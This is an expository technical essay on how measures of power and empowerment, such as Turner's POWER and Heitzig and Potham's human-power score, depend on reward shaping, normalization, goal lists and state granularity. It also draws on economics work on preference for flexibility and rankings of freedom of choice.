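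$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping never changes which policies are best. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar result in 1975. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, explain the proof by adding up the extra rewards along a path that starts in $s_0$. Each step adds the potential of the state that the agent enters, and the next step subtracts it again. With discounting and a bounded potential, only the starting term is left:

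$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every policy's value from $s_0$ changes by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. The optimal value of each state $s$ becomes $V^*_R(s) - \Phi(s)$. Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that, for any other added reward, there is some environment and some original goal for which none of the formerly best policies is still best.

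Shaping changes optimal value by an amount that depends on the state, so it can change how states rank by average optimal value. With uniform rewards from 0 to 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the village has an average optimal value of 5 and East has 6.5. If $\Phi$ is −2 in the village and 0 everywhere else, shaping subtracts 1.8 from the reward for entering the village and then adds 0.2 for each day spent there.

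| Average value | Original rewards | Shaped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the village | 5 | 7 |
| Being in East | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Taking the road to the village | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Taking the road to East | 5.85 | 5.85 |

The allowance is worth 2 to someone already in the village. For a traveller at the crossroads it is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the toll exactly cancels this, so nobody there has a reason to choose differently. However, the village now has a higher average optimal value than East.

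A modeller can produce any ranking of states in this way. If the potential for each goal equals that goal's optimal value, every state has an optimal value of 0 under every goal. The modeller can then adjust the potential to give each state any average, without changing any goal's best policies.

Turner and colleagues define POWER for rewards over states, which rules out most shaping. The toll depends on where the traveller goes next, so a reward for being at the crossroads cannot represent it. With rewards for transitions or actions, however, it is less clear what POWER should subtract. If a modeller subtracts the reward that the best policy collects on its first step, the village scores 0.7 and East still scores 0.667, so the shaped rewards reverse the order of POWER as well.

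Comparing roads from the same starting point avoids the problem with shaping. Shaping changes the value of every road from the crossroads by the same amount, so East's average lead remains 1.35. Scale still affects the comparison, because multiplying one goal's rewards changes how much that goal adds to the average lead.

Shaping can also affect the behaviour of an agent that is still learning. Wiewiora (2011) proves that shaping has the same effect on a learner's updates as starting it with different estimates of how good each action is. Good estimates can help the learner find the best policy sooner. Shaping could therefore change a version of POWER for imperfect planners by making the planner better or worse, even though the best policies stay the same.

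### A few large gains and many small losses

Scale also helps explain how an option can lead to more POWER yet be best for few goals. Turner and colleagues say optimality share reflects "median" optimal value, while POWER depends on the mean. The median does not depend on how far the largest values lie above the rest.

On the map of one-way roads, First Town had a POWER of 3/4 and Second Town had 2/3, but First Town was the right place to go next for only a third of goals. For that third, being able to live there instead of in the next-best town adds 1/4 to the daily reward on average. A third of 1/4 is 1/12, the difference between the two POWER values. For the other goals, the delay of going through First Town lowers the average daily reward by at most 0.01 at $\gamma = 0.99$. These small losses affect twice as many goals as the large gains do, so First Town is the right choice for fewer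 goals despite its higher POWER.

Rescaling goals can't reverse the order of POWER here if the traveller is perfectly patient, because every home available from Second Town is also available from First Town. In the example with $x$, $y$ and $z$, by contrast, B has the higher score only because the modeller has given one goal a large reward.

Optimality share ignores scale, which can be a weakness. Suppose one road is better than another by 1 under 51 goals and worse by 100 under 49. Its share is 51%, but most people would avoid it if they didn't know which goal they would have. However, comparing a gain of 1 with a loss of 100 makes sense only if both are in the same unit. Someone who prefers the mean for this reason has to explain what makes a unit under one goal equal to a unit under another.

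### Giving every goal an equal say

Economists have long faced this problem when comparing people. A person's preferences between gambles can show that the step from tea to coffee matters twice as much to them as the step from water to tea, but not whether the step from tea to coffee matters more to them than to someone else. Philosophers face the same problem when they are unsure which moral theory is true and want to average over several. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) compares ways of putting utility functions or moral theories on a common scale, and these methods also apply to reward functions.

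*Range normalization* gives every goal's worst outcome a reward of 0 and its best outcome a reward of 1. In the example with $x$, $y$ and $z$, this restores A's lead, 2/3 to 1/3, however large the reward for $z$ originally was. Some measures of human power do much the same by scoring each goal by the probability of attaining it. *Variance normalization* instead divides a goal's rewards by their standard deviation across outcomes, so that every goal's rewards have the same variance.

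Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge normalization methods by whether equally likely theories get equal influence over decisions. This counts against rescaling goals so that each has the same distance between its mean and maximum. Suppose one goal gives 1 to nine outcomes out of ten and 0 to the other, while a second gives 1 to only one outcome and 0 to the other nine. The goals are mirror images, but the first goal's mean is 0.1 below its maximum and the second's is 0.9 below, so equalizing those distances makes the first count nine times as much as the second. Range and variance normalization both scale the two goals equally.

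They object that range normalization uses only the two extremes. They imagine Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose best and worst outcomes involve ten billion happy or agonised lives. She gives the remaining 1% to a theory on which lying is always wrong and nearly all actions are either permitted or forbidden, with no further gradations. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. Range normalization makes the lie as bad under the strict theory as ten billion lives of agony are under utilitarianism, so she must tell the truth. Variance normalization reduces the strict theory's influence because that theory's scores are spread widely over ordinary actions, while the utilitarian extremes are rare.

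The two methods can also disagree about a choice between goals. Suppose there are ten outcomes. A broad goal, with probability 0.6, gives a reward of 1 to five of them and 0 to the rest. A narrow goal, with probability 0.4, gives a reward of 1 to only one outcome, which isn't among those five. Option A leads to an outcome that satisfies the broad goal, and option B leads to the one that satisfies the narrow goal.

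| Method | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Variance, ten outcomes | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| Variance, after splitting B's outcome into eleven | 1.39 | 0.80 |

Variance normalization puts B ahead because the narrow goal's rewards have a smaller standard deviation, 0.3 compared with 0.5, so dividing by it gives that goal a larger scale. In the last row, the modeller has listed eleven versions of B's outcome, and each goal gives all eleven the same reward. This doesn't change what anyone can achieve, but it makes the narrow goal look easy to satisfy, which puts A ahead again. Such duplicates don't affect range normalization.

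Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recognise that variance requires a measure of how much each option counts. They propose using the decision-maker's prior, the probabilities assigned to all options before seeing any evidence. Duplicates would then not change the result if the original outcome's probability were split among the eleven versions, but someone still has to supply the probabilities.

Normalizing only over the options currently available causes a different problem, which is that the resulting rankings can go in circles. Suppose three goals rank three places from best to worst. The first ranks them village, harbour, East; the second harbour, East, village; and the third East, village, harbour. With only two places on offer, range normalization gives each goal's favourite a 1 and the other place a 0. The village then beats the harbour by two goals to one, and by the same margin the harbour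 beats East and East beats the village. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every statistical method of this kind can go in circles, and they recommend normalizing over all the situations a decision-maker might face. Optimality share produces the same circle when it compares these places two at a time.

They tentatively favour variance normalization, partly because it follows from natural assumptions under both of their formal definitions of "equal say". A collaborator is less positive in the blog post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, writing that the search for a principled way to normalize each function separately had "in a certain sense" failed. Equal say may also be the wrong aim for a measure of power. If one person slightly prefers a glass of water to a glass of milk, and another wants to leave prison, giving both goals the same range or variance hides how much more the prisoner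 has at stake.

### Removing shaping before averaging

Range and variance normalization don't remove potential-based shaping, but two methods for measuring the distance between reward functions do. They were not designed to measure power, although the same steps could prepare goals for an average. Gleave and colleagues call their method EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first replaces each reward function with a standard version, called its *canonical* form:

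$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are independent random states and $A$ is a random action, each drawn from a distribution the user chooses. All shaped versions of a reward function have the same canonical form. EPIC then compares two canonical forms by their correlation, which does not depend on scale.

Applying this formula to rewards over states leads back to POWER. If $R$ depends only on the current state, two terms cancel and the canonical reward is $\gamma\,(R(s')-\bar R)$, where $\bar R$ is the average reward over the chosen distribution of states. It ignores the current state's reward and counts only what comes next. Adding up the discounted rewards, multiplying by $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ and averaging over goals gives

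$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_{C(R)}(s)\big] = \text{POWER}(s) - \mathbb{E}_R[\bar R]$$

The last term is the same for every state, so the states rank exactly as they do under POWER. This gives a second reason to subtract the current state's reward, besides the agent's lack of control over it. It also suggests a way to extend POWER to transition rewards, since the toll and allowance in the village would no longer affect the ranking.

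The choice of distributions matters more for transition rewards. EPIC draws the next state regardless of whether the agent can get there. Suppose a goal assigns 90 to travelling directly from the village to the island, which is impossible. With five equally likely places, the average reward for leaving the village rises by 18. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this lowers the village's score by 2 relative to every other place. Gleave and colleagues deliberately include impossible transitions to compare reward functions that might later apply in a different environment.

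Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, take the environment into account. They cite a theorem that two reward functions rank all policies in the same way exactly when they differ only by shaping, positive scaling and changes in how an action's reward is divided among its possible next states. (The last kind of change must leave the expected reward the same.) STARC removes all three. One way to obtain its canonical form is to choose a reference policy $\pi$ and use

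$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big]$$

where $V^\pi$ is the value of following $\pi$ and $S'$ is now a next state that the action can really produce. The same cancellation as before shows that a state's optimal value under $c(R)$ is $V^*_R(s) - V^\pi(s)$, the amount by which the best policy improves on the reference policy.

An average of this quantity would behave differently from POWER. Every policy gives the same result in the village, so the village always scores 0, even if the only possible goal is to live there, in which case POWER gives it the highest possible score. How other places rank can also depend on the reference policy. If the only goal is to live in West, East scores highly when the reference policy stays in East, and 0 when it already moves to West.

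STARC then divides the canonical reward by its size, which requires choosing a *norm*, a rule for measuring the size of a whole reward function. Skalse and colleagues prove that any distance with the guarantees they want must agree with theirs up to constant factors. But constant factors can still matter in an average. In the example with $x$, $y$ and $z$, tripling one goal's scale reversed the ranking.

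| Method | What it removes | What the modeller must still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Range normalization | A goal's zero point and unit | The list of outcomes that sets the best and worst |
| Variance normalization | A goal's unit | How much each outcome counts |
| EPIC | Shaping, constant shifts and scale | Distributions over states, actions and transitions |
| STARC | Shaping, scale and the division of reward among next states | A canonical form, such as one based on a reference policy, and a norm |

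### What people's choices reveal

One might hope to learn the right scale by observing people. Economists have studied a close relative of the power average, in which someone chooses a menu now and a dish from it later. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered people who never prefer a menu to a longer one that includes all the same dishes, and who may prefer a combined menu to each of its parts. As Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, explain, Kreps showed that under mild conditions such a person behaves as if they valued a menu $x$ at

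$$V(x)=\sum_{s}\max_{b\in x}U(b,s)$$

Each $s$ is a taste the person might have later, and $U(b,s)$ is how much they would then enjoy dish $b$. Replacing dishes with outcomes and tastes with goals gives, up to a constant factor, the average over goals of the best result for each goal.

The formula doesn't reveal which tastes the person expects. Dekel and colleagues give an example with three dishes and someone who simply prefers longer menus, a preference that two different sets of tastes explain equally well.

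| Dish | Set 1: tastes 1, 2, 3 | Set 2: tastes 4, 5, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Rice | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Soup | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 2 |

Menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6 under the first set of tastes, and 3, 5 and 6 under the second. Both sets rank the menus in the same order, although every taste in the first set has a tie between two dishes and none in the second has any ties.

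Dekel and colleagues solve this part of the problem by including lotteries in the menus. Suppose a menu offers fish, or a coin toss between rice and soup. Adding a coin toss between fish and rice is worth nothing under the first set of tastes, because no taste makes it better than both existing options. Under the second set, it raises the menu's value from 4.5 to 5, because a person with taste 5 would prefer it to both. Choices between such menus show which tastes the person considers possible, provided that the person would rank lotteries by expected utility under each taste.

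They still don't reveal the probabilities. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, writes out the reason. If a taste has probability $p_s$ and utility $U_s$, we can choose any other positive probability $\hat p_s$ and adjust the utility to compensate:

$$p_s\max_{b\in x}U_s(b) = \hat p_s\max_{b\in x}\left(\frac{p_s}{\hat p_s}\,U_s(b)\right)$$

Doing this for all tastes leaves the value of every menu unchanged. Dekel and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, "the probabilities are meaningless".

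In the example with $x$, $y$ and $z$, suppose one person's goals are equally likely and pay 1, 1 and 3. A second person has the same goals with probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, and each pays 5/3. Both people value A at 2/3 and B at 1, and they agree about every other menu of these outcomes. But the probability that A is best is 2/3 for the first person and 2/5 for the second. Menu choices can therefore reveal the weighted average without revealing whether A is more likely than not to be best, because the average depends only on the product of each goal's probability and scale.

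Dekel and colleagues suggest measuring value against something whose own value is fixed, such as money. Suppose a coin is worth 1 under every goal, and both people may later buy $z$ for two coins. The first person has a one-in-three chance of wanting $z$, at a value of 3, so the offer is worth 1/3 to them. The second never values $z$ at more than 5/3, so the offer is worth nothing to them. The two cases can therefore be told apart by how much each person would pay for the offer now. But the method works only if a coin is worth the same under every goal, which may be false if some goals cost far more to pursue than others.

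Sadowski uses public information instead of money. He imagines a retailer who will face high or low demand and can sign a contract that depends on consumer confidence. Confidence changes the probability of high demand, but not how much profit each order brings at a given level of demand. Suppose the retailer's choices between contracts show that high demand is twice as likely when confidence is high as when it is low, and that low demand is half as likely. Then the probability of high demand must be 2/3 when confidence is high and 1/3 when it is low. The method would fail if the retailer could learn nothing about demand from confidence.

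Another approach is to observe what people later choose from the menu. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for flexibility and random choice*, prove that combining these choices with earlier choices between menus can identify both the probabilities and the relative sizes of the utilities, if people correctly anticipate their later tastes. If someone ends up wanting $z$ a third of the time but gives it a weight of 1, as in the example, its reward must be 3 on a scale where the other goals have a reward of 1. This method can compare one person's goals with each other but not with another person's, because multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten changes none of that person's choices.

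## Goal sets used to measure what people can achieve

A measure can avoid comparing how strongly different people want things by considering only how likely each person is to get what they might want. Heitzig and Potham do this in a score designed for a robot whose task is to protect and increase human power. The robot uses a list of goals that a person might have instead of trying to work out anyone's actual goal, because Heitzig and Potham think goals change and behaviour doesn't reliably reveal them. Someone still has to write the list, and the choices that affect POWER also affect this score.

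### From a list of goals to a number of bits

A goal here is a set of world states, and a person attains it on first reaching any state in the set. "Being in West" is the set of all states in which the person is in West, whatever the weather. For a person $h$ with goal $g$ in state $s$, the *goal-attainment capability* is

$$C_h^g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a terminal state outside } g \\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_h^g(s')\big] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

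where $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma_h$ is a discount rate. $C$ is therefore the probability of attaining the goal, with a deduction for delay. The probabilities come from a model of how the person would behave if they had that goal, along with the likely behaviour of other people and the robot. POWER assumes the best policy for each goal, but this model can include mistakes and habits.

The person's power, in bits, is

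$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}$$

where the sum covers every goal on the list and $\zeta$ is a number above 1, for which Heitzig and Potham suggest 2.

Suppose a traveller at an inn might want to be in East, on the island, or in neither place. East is a day away. The island takes two days, and the model predicts that she will miss the last boat one time in five. The following calculation uses $\gamma_h = 0.9$ and $\zeta = 2$.

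| Goal | Capability $C$ | $C^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Be in neither place | 1 (already attained) | 1 |
| Be in East | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Be on the island | 0.9² × 0.8 = 0.648 | 0.42 |

The squares add up to 2.23, so she has $\log_2 2.23$, or 1.16 bits. If she never missed boats, she would have 1.30 bits. If she could attain $k$ goals with certainty and without delay, each would contribute 1 to the sum and she would have $\log_2 k$ bits. That is 1 bit for two goals and 3 bits for eight.

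This score can rank places differently from POWER because reaching a goal once is enough. Suppose each place on the original map is a goal and the traveller plans perfectly. The village scores 0 bits. The harbour and East both score $\log_2(1+\gamma_h^2)$, or 0.86 bits at $\gamma_h = 0.9$, because each gives access to one other place. POWER ranked East higher because a traveller can settle in West but not on the island. The modeller would have to list goals such as "spend a whole month on the island" and use states that record where the traveller has been to restore that difference.

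### What the axioms rule out

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for $I_h$ from *axioms*, conditions they want the score to meet. *Coverage* requires every state to belong to at least one goal. The person has then always attained at least one goal, so the score never falls below 0. Coverage is a weak condition, because a list with a single goal that every state satisfies would meet it and give everyone 0 bits all the time.

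*Neutrality* requires the score to depend only on how attainable the goals are, not on which goals they are, so food or liberty can't have more weight than the colour of a blanket. In the earlier example, if the goals are the prisoner's three blanket colours and the free person's two cities, the prisoner scores $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, and the free person scores 1 bit.

This ranking could affect whom the robot helps, because the robot's objective gives most weight to people with little power. With its inequality setting at 1, the robot tries to minimize the sum of $1/2^{I_h}$ across people. That sum starts at 1/3 for the prisoner plus 1/2 for the free person. If the robot can make one more goal attainable for one of them, it helps the free person, because that lowers the sum to 1/3 + 1/3 = 0.67, while helping the prisoner would lower it only to 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75.

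Another axiom requires that adding a goal the person can't reach leaves their score unchanged. This rules out a plain average, which would fall whenever the modeller added an impossible goal. The score is instead based on a total, so it rises with every reachable goal the modeller includes.

*Reliability preference* requires the score to rise when some capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. Heitzig and Potham want a choice between two certain outcomes to score higher than a choice between two coin tosses. With $\zeta = 2$, the two certain outcomes contribute 2, which gives 1 bit. The coin tosses offer four outcomes, each with probability 1/2, which contribute 4 × 1/4 = 1 and give 0 bits. With $\zeta = 1$, the two choices would score the same, which violates the axiom.

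This preference can lead the measure to value two people differently even when they are equally likely to get what they want. Suppose one person can certainly get food but never shelter, and another has an even chance of getting whichever of the two they pursue. The first contributes 1 and the second 1/2. But if each person is equally likely to want food or shelter, each has a 50% chance of getting what they want, so an average over goals would rank them equally.

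Two further axioms fix the rest of the formula. Discounting every capability by the same factor must not change the ranking, which requires a power $C^\zeta$. Scores for separate parts of life must add up, which requires the logarithm. For example, a free choice among four towns scores 2 bits and an unrelated choice between two jobs scores 1 bit, so the eight combined goals score 3 bits.

The axioms require only that $\zeta$ be above 1. Heitzig and Potham's main argument for $\zeta = 2$ is symmetry. Someone who fully controls which of $k$ outcomes happens has $\log_2 k$ bits. If chance alone decides, with equal probabilities, the person has $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$ bits, which is $-\log_2 k$ when $\zeta = 2$. But coverage rules out negative scores, because they require a starting state that belongs to no goal. Heitzig and Potham also point out that $\zeta = 2$ simplifies some related formulas,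 which is a matter of convenience.

### Splitting an outcome

Splitting an outcome into more states can raise or lower this score, depending on which sets of states count as goals and who controls which of the new states occurs. The table shows how much an outcome with probability 1 adds to the sum before and after a modeller splits it into $m$ states, with $\zeta = 2$ and no discounting.

| Who decides the version | What the list of goals contains | Contribution | With $m = 4$ |
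|---|---|---|---|
| No versions recorded | The outcome | $1$ | 1 |
| The person | Each version | $m$ | 4 |
| Chance, with equal probabilities | Each version | $m \times (1/m)^2 = 1/m$ | 1/4 |
| Chance, with equal probabilities | Each version and the original outcome | $1 + 1/m$ | 5/4 |
| Chance, with equal probabilities | Only the original outcome | $1$ | 1 |

Random detail can therefore distort the comparison more here than under POWER, where it narrowed the gap between one cabin and two inns but could not reverse their order. Suppose each inn has three rooms and the innkeeper assigns one at random. If each final state is a separate goal, each inn contributes 1/3, so the two inns together contribute 2/3. This is less than the cabin's 1, although the traveller can still choose between two inns.

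Defining goals as sets gives the modeller a way to prevent this, which independent rewards for each state did not. "Staying at the first inn" can remain a single goal however many rooms the model records, and the inns then contribute 2. But the modeller has to decide which groups of states represent something a person might want, because structure alone doesn't determine that.

### Mistakes and long menus

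Heitzig and Potham compare their score with empowerment for a single decision. Proposition 3 shows that their score is at least as high as empowerment if each final outcome is a goal, $\zeta$ is 1 and the person always makes the best choice. For example, if each of two buttons produces its own outcome 90% of the time and the other button's outcome 10% of the time, empowerment is 0.53 bits and their score is $\log_2(0.9 + 0.9)$, or 0.85. For higher values of $\zeta$, the score is at least as high as a version of empowerment that deducts $\zeta - 1$ times the uncertainty about the outcome after the person acts. Like the symmetry argument, the proof excludes the starting state from the goals.

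The inequality can fail if the person makes mistakes. Suppose both buttons work perfectly but the person presses the correct one only 60% of the time. At $\zeta = 1$, their score is $\log_2 1.2$, or 0.26 bits. Empowerment is still 1 bit, because it depends on what the buttons can do, not on how well the person uses them.

Mistakes also limit how many options the robot should offer. In Proposition 7, each of $k$ menu items attains a different goal, and the person is Boltzmann-rational, with $\beta$ measuring how reliably they choose. They pick the item they want with probability $e^\beta/(e^\beta + k - 1)$. A longer menu allows more goals but makes each one less likely, and the score is highest at

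$$k = \frac{e^\beta - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

For a person with $e^\beta = 10$ and $\zeta = 2$, the best menu has nine items.

| Items on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91% | 0.73 |
| 4 | 77% | 1.24 |
| 9 | 56% | 1.47 |
| 50 | 17% | 0.52 |

A robot that maximised empowerment would offer the menu of fifty, or a longer one if it could. Even with the nine-item menu, the person gets the wrong item 44% of the time. With $\zeta = 2$, the chance of success with the best menu is always only a little above one half if the person would otherwise choose among many items fairly reliably. Raising $\zeta$ to 3 shortens the best menu to four or five items and raises the chance of success to about three-quarters. The choice of $\zeta$ therefore determines how many errors are acceptable in exchange for more choice.

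### Choosing the goals, or trying not to

Heitzig and Potham warn that mistakes in the level of detail or the choice of goals could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models and so lead to wishful thinking. They also worry about manipulation, because someone could list one goal in many more variations than another or make some goals much broader than others. They call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

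The earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), put tighter limits on goals. The states in a goal had to be ones that a person couldn't move between, such as different final states. Heitzig and Potham suggested dividing the final states into non-overlapping groups and treating each group as a goal. The 2026 version drops this limit by stopping the calculation as soon as the person attains the goal. It also derives $\zeta > 1$ from the axioms, whereas in the 2025 version Heitzig and Potham chose it so that the robot would reduce uncertainty. The earlier equations included a particular model of human habits, mistakes and caution, but the later ones work with any model of behaviour. The earlier score could also be negative.

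In a small experiment in the 2025 paper, a locked door separated a simulated person from a green square. The robot didn't know that the person wanted to reach the square, and its list of goals contained every open cell of the grid. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way. If the list had contained only cells on the person's side of the door, opening the door would have added nothing to the person's score.

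In an appendix to the 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham offer an alternative that needs no separate list, because every state is a goal. If the states form a tree, so that no two paths lead to the same state, and the person pursues a distant state one step at a time, the score follows from

$$2^{I_h(s)} = 1 + \gamma_h^{\zeta} \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s, \text{aiming for } s')^{\zeta}\; 2^{I_h(s')}$$

The 1 stands for the present state, which the person has already attained. If different paths can lead to the same state, each possible path from the present counts as a goal in the same formula.

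This removes the choice of goals but makes the result depend entirely on the choice of states. The 2025 paper had rejected single states as goals, partly because the resulting list "would not behave well under world model refinements". The formula also counts states that the person can't avoid. With $\gamma_h$ close to 1, a prisoner with ten days left and no choices passes through eleven states and scores $\log_2 11$, or 3.46 bits. Someone with one day left and a free choice among five outcomes scores $\log_2 6$, or 2.58 bits.

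Heitzig and Potham also suggest replacing the plain sum with an expected value under a prior over goals, which the robot would update as it learned what people want. Suppose the prior gives the two cities a total probability of 0.9 and the three blanket colours 0.1. The prisoner's total is then 0.1 and the free person's is 0.9, which reverses the earlier ranking. Changing how fast the robot learns and forgets would move it between empowering people in general and helping them with particular goals. But using a prior means giving up neutrality. It also violates the axiom about unreachable goals, because any probability assigned to an impossible goal has to come from the others.

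### When empowerment guarantees reward

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train assistants to increase a form of empowerment without any list of goals. A distribution over goals becomes necessary, however, when they ask whether this helps people get what they want. Their *effective empowerment*, $\mathcal{E}$, is the discounted total of the information that a person's actions carry about later states, given how the person and the assistant actually behave. They prove that for $\gamma$ close enough to 1,

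$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \;\leq\; \frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathcal{J}$$

where $\mathcal{J}$ is the person's expected discounted reward, averaged over the goals they might have, and $\beta$ again measures how reliably they choose.

In the proof, the effect of any one action fades over a long enough period, so the action is linked to distant states only through the goal behind both. The action must therefore carry at least as much information about the goal as about those states. A Boltzmann-rational person's actions carry information about a goal only if that goal makes some actions worth more than others, so this information puts a lower limit on the average reward.

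High effective empowerment therefore guarantees a minimum average reward, but increasing empowerment does not necessarily increase the reward, which may already be well above that minimum.

The theorem assumes that the person and the assistant can reach every state through some combination of their behaviour. It also assumes a prior over rewards in which each goal, apart from a shift and a change of scale, divides a fixed amount of reward among the states, and every division is equally likely. With four places and one state for each, every place gets a quarter of the reward on average. If the modeller splits one place into three states, there are six states and that place gets half. Myers and colleagues note that other priors would need a correction favouring the states that people are more likely to value. The earlier switchboard example falls outside the theorem because none of its four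 goals gives any reward for the switches.

In the cooking game *Overcooked*, a simulated player scored more with Myers and colleagues' assistant than with one that acted randomly in all three kitchens they report. In the most cramped kitchen, the scores were 91 and 69. They also describe a case in which more empowerment would be unwelcome. A family with a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, but an assistant should not discourage them from having one. Heitzig and Potham's score could have the same problem if its list of goals contained many holiday destinations and only one goal about having children.

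### Counting options

Economists faced the same problem when they tried to measure freedom of choice. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, rank menus using three axioms:

1. All menus with only one option offer the same freedom.
2. A menu with two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared option from both, doesn't change how they compare.

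They prove that only one ranking satisfies all three axioms, the one that counts the options. Suppose $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are four different options. By the first axiom, $a$ alone ties with $c$ alone, and adding $b$ to both shows that $\{a,b\}$ ties with $\{b,c\}$. Similarly, $b$ alone ties with $d$ alone, and adding $c$ to both shows that $\{b,c\}$ ties with $\{c,d\}$. So $\{a,b\}$ ties with $\{c,d\}$, whatever the options are. Repeating the argument shows that all menus of the same size tie, and the second and third axioms rank larger menus above smaller ones.

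Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this a "naive principle". By this ranking, the prisoner with three colours of blanket has more freedom than the person with two cities, as Heitzig and Potham's score also implied. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, traces the result mainly to the first axiom. He weakens the second so that an extra option may leave freedom unchanged, and the third so that it covers only adding options. Even then, the ranking must count options, although the count may stop at some maximum. All menus with three or more options might then tie. The first axiom, like Heitzig and Potham's neutrality, prevents the ranking from depending on what the options are.

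### Options that someone would choose

Foster also considers people who don't yet know which preferences they will have. Under his *effective freedom* ranking, introduced in *Notes on Effective Freedom* (1993), one menu offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good as the other's best option under every preference the person might have. His example is Kamala, who on some nights wants films with many dances and few fights, and on others wants the opposite. A menu with the film that best suits each mood ranks above a menu with two middling films, although both have two options and her two preferences disagree about every pair of films. If she might also have a third preference that favors one of the middling films, the two menus can no longer be ranked.

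This method ranks menus by their best option when only one preference is possible. When every preference is possible, a menu beats another only if it contains everything on the other menu and more. Foster extends the method to rank all menus by counting the options that are no better than the menu's best option under any possible preference. This count gives the best-option ranking when there is one preference and Pattanaik and Xu's ranking when all are possible. The economist Kenneth Arrow, following Kreps, instead gives each preference a probability and averages the value of the best option. If all preference orderings are equally likely, this average can also depend only on the number of options, for the same reason that the average of the largest of $m$ independent uniform draws depends only on $m$.

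Several economists, including Pattanaik and Xu in later work, therefore proposed considering only preferences that a person could reasonably hold. In one version of this approach, an option counts only if at least one reasonable preference ranks it best among everything on the menus being compared. If every reasonable preference ranks living freely in some city above living in prison with a blanket of any colour, none of the three prison options counts. The free person then has more freedom, as long as at least one reasonable preference ranks one of the cities best.

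The main difficulty is deciding which preferences are reasonable. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, explains why economists didn't just use people's actual preferences. In her example, Bob wants to be a doctor, but a new government bans medical education, and he comes to prefer farming. If a ranking counts only the options Bob currently likes best, the ban reduces his measured freedom at first. Once he prefers farming, which is available with or without the ban, the ban no longer reduces it. The ranking would still show the loss if it treated wanting to be a doctor as a reasonable preference.

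People disagree about what makes a preference reasonable. One proposal derives reasonable preferences from a person's deeper values. Costella points out that people may not know how each of their values ranks the options, and that outsiders would find this even harder to discover. She argues that a person's actual preferences can be enough if the ranking uses them to judge whether an option helps the person express who they are, rather than how much they want it.

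Heitzig and Potham propose learning a prior over goals, which could understate what Bob lost through the ban. If the robot learned from what Bob pursued after the ban, it would gradually give less weight to his becoming a doctor, and lifting the ban would then add less to his score. Giving every career equal weight would still capture the full loss, but it would give the same weight to careers he never wanted.
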